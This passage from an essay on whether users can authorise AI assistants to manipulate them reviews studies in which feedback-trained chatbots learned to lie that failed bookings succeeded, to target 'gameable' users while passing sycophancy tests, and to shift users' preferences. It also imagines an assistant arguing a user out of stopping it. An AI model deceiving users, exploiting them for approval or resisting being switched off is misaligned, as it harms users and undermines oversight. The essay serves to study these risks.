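In experiments, researchers tell people what to talk about and usually pay them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by making their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Another copy of Claude sorted the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

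Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because Claude had agreed with a doubtful belief the user already held. Milder cases were more common in some areas, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent of conversations had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user. These figures are rough. Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-step scale from none to severe.

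Anthropic points out that most of these users actively sought Claude's judgment, asking questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer. Like Dana's "whatever works", their requests named a problem and left the rest open. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said the words hadn't felt like their own, even though it would be hard to say that Claude had imposed anything on them.

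To measure users' approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user were rated thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

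The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, and nobody asked the same users twice, so the ratings don't show that people like such advice at first and regret it later. The researchers also used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify people who had acted against their values, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that her colleagues are spying on her may be very grateful to it, but her gratitude is no better as evidence than that of the girlfriend who thanked her boyfriend for his remarks about her weight.

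Conversation logs can't show how users' lives went afterward. A woman who sent a break-up message that Claude wrote may be much happier for it, or miserable, and may never have gone back to say so. People who rate conversations are probably unrepresentative too, since most users leave ratings only when they are very pleased or annoyed.

### Training models on approval

Users' ratings matter more if a company trains its models on them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns that a system trained to win approval might learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Training will reinforce manipulation if it earns more approval than honesty.

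A year later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in a simulation. They took a small chatbot that already had safety training and, over repeated rounds, trained it towards the replies that got the best ratings from other AI models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

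In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who were tempted by things such as drugs. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues called "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average behaviour therefore looked fine, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no problem. Adding more safety training during the process helped little. Having another AI filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

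The simulation made the chatbot's task rather easy by giving it background notes that implied the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it. Chatbots don't get such notes about real people, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations with Dana might have plenty of clues. A bigger weakness is that the ratings were simulated, so they show what a chatbot can learn if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do.

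Later work found that the outcome depends a good deal on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three settings adapted from the earlier study, with half of the users gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less than smaller ones did, and often earned high ratings with safe replies. In the other two settings, where users asked for general advice or talked about politics, larger models exploited them more. The results depended partly on whether the model was given the role of a therapist and whether it had to guess from a user's writing that she wanted validation. All 11 models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it would be risky to assume that larger assistants are either safer or less safe.

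Sharma and colleagues ran a test closer to commercial practice. AI companies often train chatbots using scores from a "preference model", a model that predicts which replies people will like. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as ones picked at random. The preference model had also been trained to favor honest and harmless replies, which may have offset some of the appeal of flattery, but using it did little to screen out disempowering ones.

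None of these studies lasted long enough to show a slow change in what people value. Participants used the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks, while the girlfriend listened to her boyfriend for two years. To detect such a change, researchers would have to record what people wanted from their lives before they began using an assistant, ask again after a year or more, and compare them with a similar group who did without one, because people's values change anyway. If Dana no longer minded smoking after a year, she might give the assistant a very good rating.

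## Whether a user can authorise an AI assistant to steer them

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to get her to stop smoking "by whatever works". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and that plans and carries out actions for them "in line with the user's expectations". Lying to Dana may not fit this definition, because a lie works on her only if she doesn't expect it.

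The best argument for letting Dana do this is that she knows her own weakness. She has tried to quit for years and knows which arguments have failed to move her. A company that turned her down because it thought smokers can't tell what is good for them would be paternalistic in much the way Cholbi describes, even though it would only be withholding help. An assistant also has some advantages over a friend. It is available at midnight, it can keep an exact record of everything it said, and Dana can stop using it without losing a friendship.

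But refusing Dana isn't always paternalistic. A friend who hates lying and so won't lie to Dana hasn't overruled her judgment. A company might refuse because it can't tell Dana apart from a teenager with an eating disorder who wants the same help to stop eating. So the case for authorisation shows, at most, that Dana's permission could be valid, not that anyone has to act on it.

### Understanding what she agrees to

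Some conditions for valid consent are no harder to meet with an assistant than with a friend. Dana asked for help in plain words and knew she was giving permission, which she wouldn't have known if she had just ticked a box under terms she never read. The request was also her own idea. Her consent would be more doubtful if the assistant had spent two weeks frightening her about cancer and then proposed the arrangement. Competence is a little harder to judge, because a friend can hear that Dana is drunk, while an assistant that reads her messages may not notice.

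Understanding what she is agreeing to is much harder for Dana. She knew her friend well enough to guess roughly what her friend would do, but she can't predict an assistant that way. Its developers can't give her a complete list of tactics either, because they train it rather than write out what it will do. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI systems may use manipulative strategies that even their designers don't understand. For example, the assistant might learn that Dana smokes less when it messages her just after a row with her husband, and start sending its warnings only on those evenings, a tactic nobody would have thought to ask her about.

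Consent is still possible. Patients agree to take drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands, but researchers have tested those drugs on many people and have a fair idea of the worst that can happen. Dana needs similar information about the assistant, which a developer could provide by testing it on volunteers and telling her how it affected them.

Unlike a drug, however, an assistant may change after its trial. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a three-day workshop on AI agents with 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that has passed an audit may behave differently after an update, or once someone connects it to new tools. They also think the usual model of consent, in which a person agrees once to a definite action, fits agents badly, because one request can set off a long chain of actions. If the developer replaces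 the model behind Dana's assistant in the second week, her permission may then apply to something she has never dealt with.

### A company with its own interests

Dana's friend might have had a bet on whether she would quit smoking, and the company behind an assistant nearly always has money at stake. Profit alone can't invalidate her permission, since therapists charge by the hour and their patients can still consent to treatment. It matters more whether Dana knows how the company makes its money, and whether that gives it a reason to work against her. A company that charges a fixed fee for a month's help has little reason to keep her smoking, but one that earns more the longer she uses the app may lose a customer when she no longer needs it.

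Jenkins and colleagues compare two cases in which an agent gives someone the same nudge to stand up. In the first, the agent nudges her because her vital signs suggest a health risk. In the second, it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules about how customers should behave. They say the second case may be exploitative manipulation. This seems right if she doesn't know about the insurer. If she had agreed to the nudges in return for a cheaper policy, it would be harder to see them as exploitative.

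Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the risk of manipulation is especially acute when the company seeks profit and the user wants emotional support. Emotional dependence makes people easier to exploit, and a smoker who talks to an assistant every night about her worst moments may well come to depend on it.

What the company learns about Dana creates a further problem. To make her feel guilty, the assistant has to find out what she feels guilty about, and the same knowledge could help to sell her things. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the data people give an agent so that it can adapt to them may end up in advertising systems. Dana's permission doesn't cover this, just as letting a friend take the cigarettes from her bag didn't cover taking the purse. But she would probably notice a missing purse, whereas she can't easily tell that an advertiser knows she worries about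 her son.

So a company can hold the permission if Dana knows about its interests and it uses the permission only to help her quit. The permission would not cover guilt-tripping her into renewing her subscription.

### Calling it off

Dana's friend could guilt-trip her out of ending the arrangement, and an assistant may be even better at this. If Dana types that she wants to end it, the assistant may instantly send a fluent reply about what smoking will do to her family, then another. If she gave in, her permission would still be in force, but only because the assistant had argued her out of withdrawing it.

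The obvious remedy is a way to stop that doesn't involve talking to the assistant, such as a switch in the phone's settings.

Even then, stopping the assistant may not stop everything it has started. Jenkins and colleagues say that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may not be told and will carry on as if she still agreed. Suppose the assistant has told Dana's grocery service to refuse orders for cigarettes and has asked her sister's assistant to arrange a worried phone call every Sunday. If Dana presses the switch on Friday and her sister's assistant isn't told, it will still arrange the call on Sunday.

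### Changing what she wants

Dana asked for help changing her behaviour, but the easiest way to do that may be to change what she wants. Some changes of this kind are clearly part of the request. If cigarettes start to taste of burnt rubber, as the hypnotist suggested, she wants them less, which is what she hoped for.

The case is different if the assistant changes the goals by which Dana would judge its help. Suppose it finds that people quit smoking more easily when they think of themselves as athletes. Over six months it gets her to care more about running than about her choir, and to see less of her old friends, most of whom smoke. She has stopped smoking and is quite happy. But she never asked for the other changes, and the fact that they helped her quit doesn't mean her request authorised them.

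Dana can perhaps authorise an assistant to change her goals if she names the change. People do choose things partly in order to change what they care about, as when they join a religious order. Dana would be taking a bigger risk, because if the change went badly she might no longer be able to tell. Jenkins and colleagues think slight, persistent influences may be more dangerous than overt ones, because people don't notice them adding up.

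### Which Dana should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem mathematically. Their opening example is Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and doesn't mind.

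A Markov decision process, the standard model of this kind of decision, has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states" the user might be in. Each cognitive state θ includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions, and has its own reward function. The transition function now gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so an action can change both the world and how the user evaluates it.

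In this invented two-step example, only Dana's cognitive state changes, so we can write *R*(θ, *a*) for the score she gives action *a* in state θ. She starts out wanting to quit smoking. Each week the assistant can push her to quit, reassure her that the odd cigarette is fine, indulge her by ordering cigarettes and telling her to enjoy them, or do nothing. After a week of pushing she wants to quit, and after a week of reassurance or indulgence she is content to smoke. Doing nothing scores 0 and leaves her state unchanged.

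| Who is judging | Push | Reassure | Indulge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana when she wants to quit | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| Dana when she is content to smoke | −5 | 4 | 8 |

Call her cognitive state at the start θ₀, after one week θ₁ and after two weeks θ₂, and call the two actions *a*₀ and *a*₁. There are at least three ways to score a plan:

- by her initial preferences: *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₁)
- by her current preferences each week: *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁)
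- by her final preferences: *R*(θ₂, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₁)

| Plan | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, then push | 3 + 3 = **6** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Reassure, then indulge | −1 − 10 = −11 | −1 + 8 = **7** | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Indulge, then indulge | −10 − 10 = −20 | −10 + 8 = −2 | 8 + 8 = **16** |

The figures in bold are the best that any plan can achieve under each rule, and the best plan is different for each rule. Judging by final preferences favours the most thorough change, because by the end Dana no longer minds. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, since people rate the answers after reading them. Judging by current preferences is a bit more cautious because it counts Dana's unhappy first reaction, but the assistant can still make up for a small loss in the first week by making Dana easier to please in the second.

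Dana is asking for roughly what the initial rule recommends, and the rule gives a sensible answer here, but it works less well in general. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. In another of their cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant following his initial preferences should keep him writing poetry even though he would be miserable.

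Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which the assistant may act only if every version of the user would find the results at least as good as if it had done nothing. In Dana's case, only doing nothing passes. Two weeks of pushing would score −10 with the Dana who is content to smoke, so it fails. But in the example, that Dana exists only if the assistant creates her, and it seems odd to let her forbid the help that the real Dana asked for. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative and that often only inaction will pass.

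The numbers also can't show whether a change is good. Suppose they described a woman who is afraid of flying and wants to avoid it, and an assistant that could either help her stay at home or get her to enjoy flying. Many people would then want the assistant to change her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, some of which look sinister or benign depending on the story attached to the figures.

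The model also has no direct way to represent whether a person wants to be influenced, or in which ways. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one here because Dana's permission is just such a preference. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another. Dana could then give a high score to losing her craving and a low one to losing interest in her choir. But an assistant that can change her preferences could also change these scores. To prevent that, we would have to fix the scores on the day she gave permission, and then she couldn't change her mind for good reasons. An expiry date would at least limit how long she was stuck with them.

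### Three forms of permission

Dana could give the assistant an open-ended permission, limit it to techniques on a list, or add some safeguards to the list.

| Problem | "Whatever works" | Listed techniques only | List with logs, an expiry date and a separate way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't foresee the methods | Remains | Mostly solved, if the assistant keeps to the list | The same, and someone can check |
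| It talks her out of stopping | Remains | Remains, unless the list rules it out | Solved, if stopping ends everything it started |
| It gradually changes her goals | Remains | Remains, since guilt can do this too | She gets a regular chance to notice |

Open-ended permission was already too broad when Dana gave it to a friend, and it is worse with an AI assistant because she has less idea what it might include. A list of permitted tactics is much better. She might allow guilt trips and reminders of the money she has spent on cigarettes, but not messages timed to follow a row with her husband. A list of forbidden tactics wouldn't be enough, because it would miss the ones nobody has thought of. Even a list of permitted tactics protects Dana only as far as the assistant follows it, which she can't check from inside the conversation.

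Logs help with this only if someone reads them and can act. Jenkins and colleagues say that a person who oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Dana's sister might read the log each week and have a switch of her own, but she could then read about all of Dana's worst evenings. Jenkins and colleagues note that the records that make an agent accountable can become surveillance, so Dana may prefer to keep the log on her own phone and have it deleted when the permission ends.

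Expiry dates have a weakness too. If the assistant asked for permission every morning, Dana would soon agree without reading, as people do with cookie banners. Asking once a month seems more sensible, after the assistant has gone a few days without mentioning smoking. The company also shouldn't train the assistant to get renewals, or it may spend the month trying to influence Dana's next answer.

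The list could in principle include lies, such as one false warning in every ten, but it would be better to leave them out. Lying creates a problem with an assistant that it didn't create with a friend. Dana may ask the same assistant how many nicotine patches she can safely wear at once, and if she has agreed that it may lie to her about smoking, she can't rely on the answer. Miller and colleagues had the same worry about doctors who deceive their own patients. The other methods, such as guilt trips she has approved, still work partly by non-rational means, and there seems to be no good reason why she couldn't authorise them.

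### Asking questions instead

Some philosophers would rather assistants didn't steer people at all. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people now face more choices than they can handle, so they will need AI to act effectively. But if the AI helps by nudging them, their priorities will come less and less from themselves, leaving them with a kind of "autocomplete for life". Koralus wants assistants to behave more like Socrates, asking questions that help people reach their own conclusions.

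Koralus thinks Sunstein and other defenders of nudging exaggerate when they call it inevitable. Wording makes little difference to many choices, and some framing effects weaken with experience. For instance, people tend to overvalue things they own, but experienced traders do this less. Koralus also compares choices to old cities, many of which have a layout that nobody planned. A choice likewise always has some form, but nobody has to design it to produce a particular result.

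A Socratic assistant might ask Dana what she was doing just before each of her last five cigarettes. She might realise that she always smokes after talking to her mother, and decide to go for a walk instead. This would help her without manipulation, so the assistant would not need her permission to manipulate her. But Dana already knows why she should quit, and she may answer every question well and still smoke. A question such as "What would your son say if he could see you now?" can also steer her by making her feel guilty.

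Koralus's main worry is that if a few systems nudge very large numbers of people, those people will stop trying things for themselves and learning from one another's mistakes. This objection is strong against a company that picks goals for its users, but weaker against Dana, who picked the goal and can pick the methods. The two approaches also work well together, since the assistant could begin by asking Dana what she would hate it to do and use her answers to write the list.

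### What European law allows

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI manipulation, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
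- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article doesn't mention consent, but the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes a newer ban in the same Act as covering "non-consensual" sexual and intimate content, so a person's consent affects what that ban forbids.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. According to the guidelines, the system isn't manipulative if it operates openly and its users freely consent. These users know what kind of influence they have agreed to but don't notice each instance of it, so the Commission seems to accept that people can consent to a type of influence.

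Telling people about a technique isn't always enough, however, because the guidelines also ban techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. If Dana could see exactly what her assistant was doing but couldn't help giving in, the ban would still apply.

Under the guidelines' reading of recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, the ban doesn't affect lawful medical treatment. A clinic may use subliminal AI techniques to treat a mental illness or in physical rehabilitation if it follows the law and medical standards, which require explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative. An ordinary assistant on Dana's phone isn't medical treatment, so this wouldn't help the company that made it.

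It probably doesn't need the help, because the guidelines describe a case very similar to hers. In that case, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up bad habits such as smoking. The Commission says this isn't likely to cause significant harm, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. The example doesn't specify whether the smokers agreed. So the chatbot falls outside the ban because of its benefits, and apparently would even if the smokers had never asked to be steered.

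Dana therefore can't waive the ban, but she probably won't need to. Her informed agreement can be part of why an assistant isn't manipulative in the Commission's sense. If the assistant were likely to do her serious harm, her agreement probably wouldn't keep it outside the ban. Another chatbot in the guidelines is meant to promote a healthy lifestyle but exploits people's weaknesses and gets them to exercise without resting or drinking water. The Commission says the ban would cover this even if the company never intended it.

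According to the guidelines, EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they don't cause significant harm. A company that lied to Dana to keep her subscribed could break that law without violating Article 5.

Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that develops slowly. A chatbot might worsen someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant, and telling her that she is talking to an AI wouldn't stop her from becoming attached to it. Under the guidelines, psychological harm that builds up over time can still count. But someone would have to show that the chatbot caused it, which would be difficult if no single conversation looked harmful.

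The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The ban itself is binding, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that national authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

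### What a developer allows

A developer can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Unlike Article 5, this commitment doesn't depend on significant harm, and it makes no exception for people who ask to be manipulated.

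Whether OpenAI's commitment rules out Dana's request depends on what "manipulation" means. On Noggle's account, an excessive guilt trip is manipulation even if she agreed to it. In the Commission's sense, it may not be, if she knows what the assistant is doing and has freely accepted it. The part of the commitment about autonomy is easier to reconcile with her request, since on Wilkinson's view an influence she has agreed to doesn't violate her autonomy. So OpenAI could allow the guilt trips on Dana's list without obviously breaking its commitment. It could also refuse them, as a doctor might refuse to scare her, without denying that her permission was valid.
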